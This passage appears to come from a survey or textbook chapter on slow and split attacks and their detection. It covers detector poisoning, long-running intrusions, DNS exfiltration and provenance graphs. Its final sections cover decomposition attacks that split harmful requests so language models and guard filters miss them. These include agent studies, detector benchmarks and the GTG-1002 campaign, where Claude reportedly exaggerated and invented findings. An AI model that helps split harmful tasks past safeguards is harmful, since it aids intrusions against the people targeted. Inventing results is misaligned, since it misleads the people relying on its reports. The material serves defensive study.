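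Rubinstein and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first knew nothing about the network's traffic, the second could see the traffic on one link, and the third could see every link and knew the future traffic. The third is unrealistic, but they included it to find the most damage that poisoning could do.

*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) calls this an *integrity attack* because it makes the detector miss later attacks. Poisoning can also disrupt honest users' activity.

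### A detector that resists poisoning

PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and squaring gives extreme values a lot of weight. Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance with the *median absolute deviation*, the median distance from the median.

The values 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 102 to 200, the standard deviation rises to 40, but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

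The new detector, also called ANTIDOTE, combined this measure with a threshold that allowed for more large deviations than a bell curve predicts. Under poisoning, it missed fewer attacks than the original, discarded more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly every route through the network. Without poisoning, the two detectors made about the same number of errors.

These results come from one network, the American research backbone Abilene. Every attacker in the study except the all-knowing one added chaff to a single route, so the results don't show how well the detector would resist a realistic attacker who controlled many routes.

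### What happens when the threshold follows the attacker

A simpler detector shows why retraining is risky. Suppose it monitors how much data an account uploads each day, and raises an alarm if the amount is more than 20% above the baseline. The baseline starts at 100 megabytes and is a moving average that gives each new day a weight of 10%:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's uploads

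An attacker who controls the account uploads exactly 20% more than the baseline every day. The first day's 120 megabytes raise the baseline from 100 to 102, so the attacker can upload 122.4 the next day. The baseline grows by 2% a day and doubles in 35 days. On day 109, the attacker uploads more than 1,000 megabytes without an alarm. Excluding suspicious days from the average would not stop the attack, because the detector never marks any of these days as suspicious.

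Freezing the baseline would permanently limit the attacker to 120 megabytes a day. But if the owner's legitimate use grows by 2% a month, it will pass 120 megabytes after ten months, and the detector will then raise an alarm every day.

Other remedies fall between the two. For each baseline, the table shows how long an attacker needs to double it and how long false alarms last if the owner's honest use suddenly doubles. The calculations assume that honest use is otherwise constant and that the baseline includes days that raised alarms.

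| Baseline | Time for an attacker to double it | False alarms after honest use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 35 days | 11 days |
| Median of the last 29 days | 60 days | 15 days |
| Moving average, with an extra alarm if it exceeds 1.5 times its value 90 days earlier | 105 days | 94 days |
| Average of the account's whole history, 100 days long at the start | 8.5 years | 200 days |
| Frozen | Never | Until somebody resets it |

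The median resists a burst of bad data. It stays at 100 megabytes as long as the attacker controls no more than 14 of the 29 days. But after 15 days of uploads at 120 megabytes, most of the window is bad and the median jumps to 120. The attacker can then upload 144 megabytes a day and repeat the process. Robust statistics such as the median and the median absolute deviation work only while most of the data is good.

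Comparing the baseline with an older one helps against slow poisoning, but the older baseline is also slow to reflect changes in honest users' behaviour. An average over the whole history is even slower, because each new day counts for less as the record grows. The attacker needs years to shift it, but an honest user who changes jobs could set off alarms for more than six months.

If the detector leaves out the days that raised alarms, as the original backbone detector did, none of these baselines adapts to the sudden change. The false alarms then continue until somebody confirms that the new behaviour is legitimate. Leaving those days out protects the baseline but adds to the operator's work.

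The defender can also look for an excess that persists. A CUSUM with an allowance of 5% would eventually catch an account that stayed 20% above its baseline. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to stay only about 5% above the baseline, which would then take about 139 days to double.

### Limiting the attacker's share of the data

In the upload example, the attacker controls all the data the detector learns from. Poisoning is harder when honest users supply some of that data, because their data keeps pulling the baseline back.

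Suppose the detector uses one moving average for a group of accounts. Honest accounts upload 100 megabytes a day, and accounts under the attacker's control upload 20% more than the baseline. If the attacker controls a share *p* of the accounts, the baseline stops rising when it equals the group's average:

baseline = *p* × 1.2 × baseline + (1 − *p*) × 100

An attacker with a tenth of the accounts can raise the baseline only to about 102 megabytes, however long the attack lasts. With half the accounts, the attacker can raise it to 125 megabytes, and with five-sixths or more there is no limit. But a shared baseline fits some people badly. Someone whose work requires large uploads will cause false alarms, and if someone normally uploads very little, an attacker could misuse their account without exceeding the group's limit.

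*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on poisoning for a related kind of detector, which flags anything too far from the average of past data. An unconstrained attacker can poison this detector effectively, but suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. The analysis considers constraints such as limited control over the traffic and a cap on the false-alarm rate.

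A cap on false alarms can help because moving the average towards the attacker's data also moves it away from honest behaviour, so the detector starts to flag honest users. An operator who notices the extra alarms can stop the retraining. The upload detector would not produce these extra alarms, because it flags only large amounts, and raising its limit makes honest users less likely to trigger it.

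## Intrusions that last for months, 2010 to 2026

Spies who break into a computer network usually want to stay there, and security researchers call such an intrusion an *advanced persistent threat* (APT). *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 300 reports of these intrusions and found that most went through some or all of the same stages. The intruders break in, set up a way to send commands, gain administrator rights, look around, move to other machines, copy what they came for and delete their traces.

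A stage of an intrusion may take only minutes, and weeks can pass before the next one, so a detector with a one-hour window has very little to add up. A longer window helps less than it does against port scans, because the intruders split the attack into different kinds of steps instead of repeating one kind. If they also have a real employee's password and use the tools that came with the operating system, their actions look much like an administrator's.

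### Two intrusions by state-sponsored groups

Microsoft (2024) discovered intruders in its corporate network on 12 January 2024. It identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state, and traced the attack back to late November 2023. The group had guessed the password of an old test account, then used that account's permissions to get into a very small percentage of the company's email accounts.

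The group used *password spraying*, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), the group targeted only a limited number of accounts and made few attempts, to avoid triggering the limits on failed logins. It also sent the attempts through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home connections. Counting failures across the whole site, as Javed and Paxson did, is less useful when there are so few. A second login factor, such as a code from a phone, would have been a better defence, but the test account didn't have one.

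Microsoft's *Chinese threat actor Storm-0940 uses credentials from password spray attacks* (2024) describes a campaign run through a network of hijacked home and small-office routers, which gave the attackers thousands of addresses. Microsoft found that in about 80% of cases they made only one sign-in attempt per account per day. No limit per account or per address would catch this, but a site-wide count of attempts could if they tried enough accounts at one company.

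Volt Typhoon, a group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, stayed hidden for much longer. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (February 2024), a joint advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group relies on valid accounts and on *living off the land*, which means using software already on the victim's machines. It also studies each target extensively beforehand, which gives it a good idea of what will look normal there, and adapts its methods to what it learns.

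The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations. According to the NSA, which co-wrote the advisory, the intruders were preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in the event of a major crisis. Until then, an intruder who only maintained access might cause no loss that the victim would notice, whereas a bank can discover a salami fraud by finding that money is missing.

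### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms measure *dwell time*, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the firm's 2025 investigations, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs at the victim under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, lasted 393 days on average.

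The overall median has fallen a long way, from 146 days in 2015 according to Fixed Intel, a site that reposts press coverage. Detectors may not have improved as much, because some attackers reveal themselves. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. A year with more ransomware will therefore tend to have a shorter median, even if defenders get no better at finding spies.

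The figure also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered and those that victims handled without Mandiant. If investigators find a five-year-old intrusion in 2026, it was missing from the statistics for each of the previous five years. Better detection can even raise the median by uncovering more old intrusions.

Even a discovered intrusion may have no reliable start date. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so at least half of those intrusions lasted longer than such logs are kept. For an intrusion of 393 days, 90-day logs would be missing the first 303 days, including the break-in. Other records never existed, because spies deliberately choose routers and other network devices that can't run the usual monitoring software, as Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026*. Mandiant recommends keeping logs for much longer and copying them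 to a central store, since some intruders erase the logs on the machines they control.

### Stealing data through domain-name lookups

Once inside, an intruder can get data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to turn names like login.example.com into numeric addresses. A lookup of any name ending in example.com can reach a server run by the owner of example.com. Malware can therefore encode a stolen card number as the first part of a name in a domain the thief owns, then look up that name. The thief's server reads the number from the request. Few organisations can block DNS, because most internet services depend on it.

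*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) describes a detector for this kind of theft. The detector groups lookups by the domain that receives them rather than the machine that sends them, much as a bank can total transfers by recipient.

Every hour, the detector calculates six features of each domain from the previous six hours of lookups. Three are the average length of the names looked up, how unpredictable their characters are, and the share of each name taken up by its longest English word. Encoded data tends to produce long, jumbled names without real words. Two more are the number of different names and the share of lookups that are not repeats, because a thief rarely sends the same data twice, whereas people keep returning to the same websites. The last is the share of lookups that ask for an ordinary numeric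 address, since other types of request allow longer replies.

The detector then scores each domain with an *isolation forest*. This method repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts the splits needed to separate one domain from all the others. An unusual domain needs only a few. Nadler and colleagues trained the method on one day of traffic, which they presumed to be clean, and set the threshold to flag about two domains in 100,000.

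They tested it on the following six days of traffic from at least 100,000 users, with up to 47 million lookups an hour. They mixed in two tools that pass ordinary internet traffic through DNS, along with simulations of two real pieces of malware. One was FrameworkPOS, which thieves used to steal 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot over six months in 2014. The detector caught all four. It also wrongly flagged 18 domains in the six days, and after the first two days it flagged at most one new domain a day. Twelve of the 18 belonged to security services that use DNS to exchange data for legitimate reasons, such as looking up a suspicious file. An administrator can permanently exempt these domains.

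Two earlier detectors, which examined consecutive lookups from all users together, caught both tools but neither piece of malware. One of them measured how far the average unpredictability of 2,000 lookups differed from normal. The two tools shifted this average by about 1.7, but the two pieces of malware shifted it by only 0.02 and 0.10, well within the usual spread of 0.54. The comparison is approximate because Nadler and colleagues had to rebuild both detectors and choose some of the thresholds themselves.

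The malware was slow only in comparison with the tools. The simulated FrameworkPOS sent three lookups a second, or almost 65,000 in each six-hour window, and the other malware sent one every 1.5 seconds. The detector caught both within an hour, so the experiment shows that grouping by domain works but provides little evidence about whether a six-hour memory is long enough.

To save computing time, the detector ignores any domain that receives fewer than ten different names in six hours. A name can hold at most 255 characters, so this lets through about 9 kilobytes a day per domain, or just over 3 megabytes a year. At one card number per lookup, stealing 56 million of them would take more than 4,000 years, but 3 megabytes is enough for a great many passwords. The limit also applies to each domain separately, and Nadler and colleagues assumed that a thief uses only one. They knew of no malware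 that broke this assumption, and left theft through several domains to future work.

### Linking events by cause

A DNS detector works on one stage of an intrusion. To connect the stages, researchers used the *provenance graph*, a record of which programs, files and network connections have influenced one another.

Suppose a web browser saves an attachment on 1 March. On 20 March, someone opens the attachment, which starts a program. The program reads the payroll file on 2 May and sends data to an outside address on 30 June. Each event is ordinary, and a detector with a one-week window would never analyze two of them together.

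The operating system can record every time a program reads or writes a file, starts another program or uses the network. Monitoring software turns each record into an arrow pointing the way the information flowed. The first event becomes an arrow from the browser to the attachment, and the second becomes an arrow from the attachment to the program it started. When the program reads the payroll file in May, the software adds an arrow from that file to the same program, and in June it adds one from the program to the outside address.

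The result is a connected path from the browser to the outside address, with the payroll file feeding into it. The software follows arrows instead of searching a period of time, so the dates no longer matter. The intruders can't easily avoid leaving a path because each stage depends on the one before; for example, they have to read the payroll file before they can send it.

But busy programs connect almost everything. A browser may save hundreds of files, and one program may write a log file that several others read. Milajerdi and colleagues give the example of a hijacked web server that writes to its error log. When an administrator later displays the log, the graph contains a path from the intruder to the administrator's command. A detector that treats every such path as evidence will soon connect the intrusion to most of what happens on the machine.

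### Scoring the stages of an attack

HOLMES, the detector Milajerdi and colleagues built, reduces this problem by counting how many separate programs an intruder would have to hijack to control the whole path. A hijacked web server controls any program it starts, so a path between the two counts as one. The administrator's command started independently, so the path through the error log counts as two. HOLMES drops paths above a set limit. This limit was three in the tests, so HOLMES would still have kept the path through the log.

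HOLMES then searches the graph for suspicious steps, using rules based on a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most rules require a link to an earlier step. Reading a sensitive file, for instance, only counts if the program has a close enough link to a suspected break-in. HOLMES ignores steps that occurred regularly during a training period, unless the program transfers more data than it did then. If a web server normally reads the password file once, when it starts, HOLMES won't ignore a second read.

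Each connected group of steps gets a score. HOLMES divides an attack into seven stages and takes the most serious step in each. A low-severity step is worth 2 points, a medium one 6, a high one 8 and a critical one 10, while a stage with no suspicious steps is worth 1. It multiplies the seven values, after raising each to a power that grows from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last:

score = *S*₁^1.1 × *S*₂^1.2 × … × *S*₇^1.7

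No single step can score more than about 50 in HOLMES. But in one test, an attack that began when a user visited a malicious website completed five of the seven stages and scored 1,163,881. Repeating a step adds nothing, so reading a thousand sensitive files scores the same as reading one. HOLMES never reduces a score with age, so an intruder can't lower it by waiting.

Milajerdi and colleagues first used recordings from seven computers, covering 20 days in all, made during exercises in which professional testers played the attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised the exercises. The recordings contained nine attacks, which made up less than 0.001% of the data. The lowest-scoring attack got 608 and the highest-scoring harmless activity got 338, so any threshold between the two would have separated them, but choosing a threshold after seeing the scores makes this an easy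 test.

A two-week live exercise was harder because the team fixed the threshold at 1,378 beforehand and didn't know which attacks to expect. They observed no missed attacks, but there were some false alarms. These occurred when system administrators logged in from addresses that HOLMES did not treat as trusted, and it added up everything they did afterwards as if it were one attack. The team proposed trusting programs started through a proper login. That would remove these false alarms but also help an intruder like Volt Typhoon, who logs in with a valid account.

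The paper doesn't report how many false alarms there were. In another two weeks of harmless activity, HOLMES raised none. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a detector that averaged one false alarm a week would have about a 14% chance of raising none in two weeks.

### How much history to keep

HOLMES keeps the whole graph in memory. It stores each event in less than five bytes on average, partly by leaving out events that wouldn't change which items depend on which. An analyst has to read only a much smaller graph. In one case, HOLMES reduced ten million records to 16 suspicious steps.

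The full graph still grows almost in proportion to the number of events. A single computer can produce tens of millions of events a day. At five bytes per event, ten million events take up 50 megabytes. The test machine had 150 gigabytes of memory, enough to monitor 100 computers for a month, but only seven for the length of a 393-day intrusion.

*UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector whose memory use doesn't depend on how long it runs. The detector learns what a computer's graph normally looks like and raises an alarm when the graph changes in an unfamiliar way, without using any rules about attacks.

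UNICORN labels every item in the graph with what led to it, up to three arrows back. In the payroll example, the label for the outside connection in June would cover the program that made it, the attachment and the payroll file, and the browser that saved the attachment. UNICORN then counts how often each label occurs and compresses the counts into a summary of 2,000 numbers, called a *sketch*. In the team's tests, this took about 680 megabytes of memory.

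UNICORN gradually reduces its counts as new events arrive, but it keeps what is relevant to current activity. When the program sends data in June, the new label includes the attachment from March at full weight. The three-arrow limit is still a window, but it is measured in steps of cause and effect instead of hours. If the intruder's actions passed through several more programs and files, no single label would connect the beginning to the end.

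Looking further back reduced false alarms in one test. When its labels reached back one arrow, UNICORN wrongly flagged 96 of 125 harmless recordings of activities such as watching videos and reading email. When they reached back three arrows, it flagged two. On other data, lengthening the labels eventually made detection worse because they included irrelevant details that hid the attack.

UNICORN detected attacks best when it forgot slowly, and poorly when it never forgot anything or forgot everything at once. Han and colleagues also varied how often it made a new sketch. It worked well with one sketch every 3,000 arrows but caught no attacks with one every 500, because sketching that often in effect split each attack into changes too small to stand out from one sketch to the next.

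### Results on easy and hard data

Han and colleagues tested UNICORN on three sets of recordings from the live DARPA exercise and on two simulated attacks of their own. In the simulations, a company's server automatically downloaded software that the attacker had tampered with.

| Data | Harmless recordings | Attack recordings | Attacks caught | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, FreeBSD computers | 66 | 8 | 100% | 98% |
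| DARPA, Android phones | 43 | 51 | 100% | 98% |
| DARPA, Linux computers | 2 | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated attack 1 | 125 | 25 | 96% | 85% |
| Simulated attack 2 | 125 | 25 | 80% | 75% |

The DARPA results are weaker evidence than they look. The team trained on 90% of the harmless recordings and tested on the other 10%, or about seven recordings from the FreeBSD computers and four from the phones. The Linux computers had only two harmless recordings in total, so the perfect score there is almost no evidence about false alarms. The testers who played the attackers also generated the harmless background activity, which may have been simpler than the work of a real office.

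Han and colleagues say the simulated attacks were harder to detect partly because the researchers played both attacker and victim, so the attacker already knew what to do. The attackers in the DARPA exercise had to search for weaknesses, which left unusual traces. A group that studies its target as thoroughly as Volt Typhoon does is probably closer to the simulations.

In those two tests, UNICORN classified 25 harmless and 25 attack recordings at a time. The percentages in the table imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless recordings in the first simulation and about 27% in the second. Real attacks are much rarer than one recording in two. If one recording in 1,000 contained an attack, Axelsson's formula implies that only about one alarm in 330 in the second simulation would be real, instead of three in four.

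Han and colleagues designed UNICORN for servers that do the same work every day, and they acknowledge that employees' computers are harder for it to handle because people use them in many ways. To prevent poisoning, they stopped it from learning after the training period, so when a computer's legitimate work changes, an administrator has to retrain UNICORN on data known to be free of attacks.

It is hard to be sure that any data is free of attacks. Both HOLMES and UNICORN assume the computer is clean when monitoring begins. If an intruder has already been inside for two years, UNICORN may learn the intruder's activity as normal. HOLMES has no record of the break-in, so it cannot connect the later steps to it.

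### Imitating a normal graph

Wagner and Soto had shown that an attacker could evade system-call detectors by making the attack look normal. Han and colleagues expected this to be harder with graphs, because the attacker would have to imitate the connections between programs and files as well as the order of events, without spoiling the attack. UNICORN also uses random sampling to make its sketches, so an attacker can't be certain that the sketch of an imitation will look normal. But in 2023, Goyal and colleagues showed that mimicry attacks work against provenance-graph detectors too.

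UNICORN compares graphs by the proportions of different labels, not their absolute numbers, which may be a weakness. If an attack adds 50 unfamiliar labels, they make up 5% of a total of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a total of 100,000. The same attack is therefore harder to notice on a busy machine, or on one where the intruder has also generated a lot of harmless activity.

HOLMES bases its score only on the most serious step in each stage, so extra harmless activity doesn't lower it. An intruder can instead try to keep the stages apart. Milajerdi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks in at several points, with no information flowing between them, will produce several graphs. HOLMES scores each graph separately, so the attack may never reach the threshold.

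## Harmful requests split into harmless-looking ones

Someone can learn a secret from a database even when every answer it returns is permitted. Suppose a company lets its staff look up salary totals but not individual salaries. An employee looks up the total for ten colleagues, which is $500,000, and then the total for nine of them, which is $410,000. The difference shows that the tenth earns $90,000, though neither total alone reveals anyone's pay. This is slicing by meaning, because the employee split a forbidden question into two permitted ones.

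A decomposition attack splits a harmful request to a language model into several that look harmless. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check each request and response. To catch a split request, they also have to work out which requests belong together and who sent them.

### Four permitted totals

An obvious defence is for the database to refuse totals for very small groups. It must also refuse totals for very large ones, because subtracting a large group's total from the whole payroll reveals the pay of the few people left out. Suppose a company with 100 employees allows questions only about groups of 10 to 90 people.

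In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed that such a rule usually fails. Say half the employees are women, and an attacker wants to know what the company's only lawyer earns. The attacker asks for four totals:

- all the women: $2,600,000
- all the men: $2,500,000
- everyone who is a woman or the lawyer: $2,600,000
- everyone who is a man or the lawyer: $2,590,000

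The last two totals add up to the whole payroll with the lawyer's salary counted twice. Subtracting the first two totals leaves that salary, $90,000. Each total covers 50 or 51 people, and the attacker didn't need to know whether the lawyer was a man or a woman.

The group "women" is the *tracker*, and the attacker can reuse it to look up anybody else. Any group of 20 to 80 people would work here, so the attacker could use almost any common characteristic. The database could compare each question with the same user's earlier ones, but two users could each ask half the questions and share the answers.

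### A budget for answers

Removing names from the data doesn't solve the problem either. People could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of other details, as *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) recounts. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork proposed in 2006, instead limits what all the answers together can reveal.

The database adds random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any given answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11.

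The factors multiply from one answer to the next, so the values of ε add up. Ten answers at 0.1 each add up to 1, which allows a factor of 2.7. The operator sets the total in advance, as a *privacy budget*, and the database stops answering when users have used it up. Asking the same question repeatedly to average out the noise doesn't help, because each repeat uses as much of the budget as a new question.

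If no salary exceeds $100,000, a standard method adds noise with an average size of $100,000/ε, or $1 million at ε = 0.1. That much noise makes the total for ten employees useless, so the subtraction is useless too. For a company with 10,000 employees and a payroll of $500 million, the same noise is an error of only 0.2%.

Users who might cooperate have to share one budget. If ten people each had a budget of 1 and pooled their answers, their combined budget would be 10, and the factor would rise from 2.7 to about 22,000. But one busy user can use up the shared budget for everyone.

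### What safe answers can leak

Glukhov and colleagues wanted a similar guarantee for language models. They distinguished two kinds of attacker. One wants the model to produce a forbidden response, usually through a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. The other wants forbidden knowledge and tries to piece it together from acceptable responses. A filter that checks each response individually can stop the first attacker but may have nothing to block from the second.

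They measured leakage by how much the responses increase the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = *p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

If the attacker's belief in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the attacker is still very unlikely to settle on that answer.

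Suppose a safety mechanism keeps the expected leakage from any one response below ε (a different quantity from the ε in differential privacy). Glukhov and colleagues proved that for *k* responses:

total expected leakage ≤ *k*ε + *D*

*D* measures how much the responses depend on each other once the correct answer is known. If they are then independent, *D* is zero and the limit grows with the number of questions. *D* is large in the salary example, because somebody who already knows the tenth salary can work out either total from the other. Each total alone leaks almost nothing, so *k*ε is tiny, and only *D* accounts for what the two reveal together.

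A provider can meet the limit by returning blank responses at random. Suppose one ordinary response can leak at most 0.5, and the provider wants 100 responses to leak no more than 1 in total. Even if *D* is zero, each response may leak only 0.01, so the model can give a real response only 2% of the time. Honest users lose 98% of the model's usefulness wherever the provider uses this mechanism.

Less crude mechanisms may preserve more usefulness, but Glukhov and colleagues also derived a limit on how useful any of them can be. If an honest user needs the same knowledge as an attacker, withholding it from the attacker also withholds it from the user. The result is more useful as a warning than as a design, because a provider would have to calculate the worst leakage over every possible question and every attacker's existing beliefs.

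Another experiment used biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter had flagged. On biology, split questions leaked about twice as much information as a common jailbreak and set off the filter less often. On chemistry, the advantage was clear with one of the two attacking models but could have been chance with the other.

### Two models that are safe separately

The provider may not receive all the pieces. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) studied attackers who give harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker, less strict model.

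One test measured how often models could write working programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Mistral 7B gained less, going from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they support Jones and colleagues' conclusion that developers can't establish a model's safety by testing it in isolation.

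### Refusals in 2026

Newer models are much better at recognising a harmful task when they receive all of it at once. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested seven models as agents on 253 tasks, such as falsifying audit records, changing invoices and stealing data. The agents worked in a simulated company with a real database, file storage and messaging system. They received each task either whole or split into three to nine separate steps, in which case they had no memory of the earlier steps.

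Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88% and 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks arrived in steps, these agents refused a step in only 6% to 17% of the tasks, and the share they completed in full rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the whole tasks and 2% of the split ones.

Better filters for single requests would not have helped much. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled about 97% of the separate steps harmless, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed with the labels. When an agent failed at a split task, it had usually made a mistake rather than refused. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same companies. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

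The agents forgot the earlier steps, but the results of those steps remained in the database and files. A company running such systems could therefore try to link the steps through its own records, much as HOLMES links programs and files, even if the requests came from different accounts. Kothamasu and colleagues tested no defences, so their study doesn't show how well this would work. It also doesn't show how often the agents would have refused if they had remembered the earlier steps.

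### Telling split requests apart

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wanted to measure how well a provider could detect split requests. They couldn't use a leading test of hazardous knowledge because two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of its questions, which left almost no refusals for attackers to get around.

They therefore had a model write thousands of harder and more harmful questions, a process they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They kept the questions that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and three stronger models answered the same way. Only 50 biology questions passed, plus a smaller set on computer security. Some of the answers may be wrong, because models supplied them rather than human experts.

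On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the correct answer about 1% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused. By splitting the questions, an attacker with a weak model got about half of them right. But the benefit depends on the attacker's own model. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model that anyone can download, got 73% of the questions right on its own and did no better with GPT-5's help.

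Brown and colleagues then tested detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The harmless cases were pieces of hazardous-knowledge questions that models readily answer, so they covered similar subjects to the harmful cases.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Brown and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a fifth of the harmful and harmless prompts, which raised its AUC to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests. Even with training examples from the same attacker, which a real provider wouldn't have, the detector still ranked a harmful split request below a harmless one about a quarter of the time.

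### Why the latest requests are the wrong ones to keep

A detector can do better by examining many requests from one user. The simplest version reads only the latest 30 or so, because a model can consider a limited amount of text at once. This works if half the user's requests are harmful, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of that set by also sending many ordinary requests.

If each request has a 1% chance of being harmful, a window of 30 requests contains no harmful ones 74% of the time. Revealing a combination takes at least two harmful requests in the same window, which happens only about 4% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to slow down, because the window covers a number of requests rather than a period of time.

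Brown and colleagues instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they were, as SPICE kept the most unusual packets. The fine-tuned guard model scored every request, and a second model read the top 30 and judged the user. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the fine-tuned guard model in both roles, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A collection of requests is apparently more useful to a model that can reason about how they fit together.

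The method still depends on each harmful request looking somewhat suspicious. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, four of them harmful. With an AUC of 0.76, the guard model ranks an average of about 95 harmless requests above each harmful one. The second model sees only the 30 top-ranked requests, so some of the harmful ones will probably not reach it.

The next table shows how many alarms were real when the detectors caught 90% of the harmful cases.

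| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Real alarms, judging single requests | Real alarms, judging the 30 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

More than 80% of the second detector's alarms were false in every row. (The paper labels this figure the false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless users the detector flagged.)

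The table also makes the second detector's advantage look larger than it is. The first detector seems to count harmful requests, which get rarer from row to row, while the second counts harmful users, whose number needn't change. Axelsson described this effect of the unit of analysis. The rise in AUC is better evidence that keeping suspicious requests helps.

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports a more encouraging result for a lightweight model that judges each new request together with the earlier ones. The model achieved a "defense success rate" of 93% and remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks. The paper calls the problem "surprisingly easy". The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and measures differ, and a success rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. Both methods also need to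 receive all the pieces of a split request.

### An espionage campaign at several requests a second

Anthropic detected the best-documented real case in mid-September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

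The group's software divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as checking a password or scanning for weaknesses, that looked legitimate separately. It also kept track of the overall plan, so Claude didn't need to know it. The operators also falsely claimed that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, so the case doesn't show how far splitting the work would have got them by itself.

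The group split the campaign into harmless-looking requests but did not spread them out over time. At the campaign's peak, its software made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People mainly chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen passwords or deciding what data to take. In one example, they spent 2 to 10 minutes on a stage that took Claude 1 to 4 hours.

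According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. This suggests that the total amount of activity exposed the attackers when the separate tasks did not. But the report doesn't explain what the detector measured or how long the campaign had run before then. A slower group might have avoided detection for longer, but it would have attacked fewer targets. Claude also hindered the attackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, including passwords that didn't work.

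The published evidence is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic could see only what happened on its service. Such cases are also more likely to become known if the attackers are fast and conspicuous.

### Linking one user's sessions

In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) recreated GTG-1002 and 23 other campaigns to test whether a detector could connect steps from separate sessions. Their software links an agent's actions if they share a session, a file or a web address, or have similar contents. As in a provenance graph, the linked actions can be weeks apart. The team then trained seven classifiers on these records to recognise harmful actions.

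Across all the campaigns together, the classifiers had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of harmful actions the classifier catches.

The best classifier's scores for individual campaigns ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, with GTG-1002 and one other campaign scoring highest. It classified about 95% of actions correctly in every campaign, but Mehta and colleagues tested each campaign against the full set of harmless actions. The campaign that scored 0.06 had very few harmful actions, so false alarms far outnumbered correct ones, a problem that would be worse on a real service.

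The harmless sessions were also artificial. Claude wrote them to resemble the attacks, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have picked up an unmeasured difference. In an early version, the harmless sessions were unrelated to one another, which made them almost trivial to distinguish from the attacks.

### Work spread over thousands of accounts

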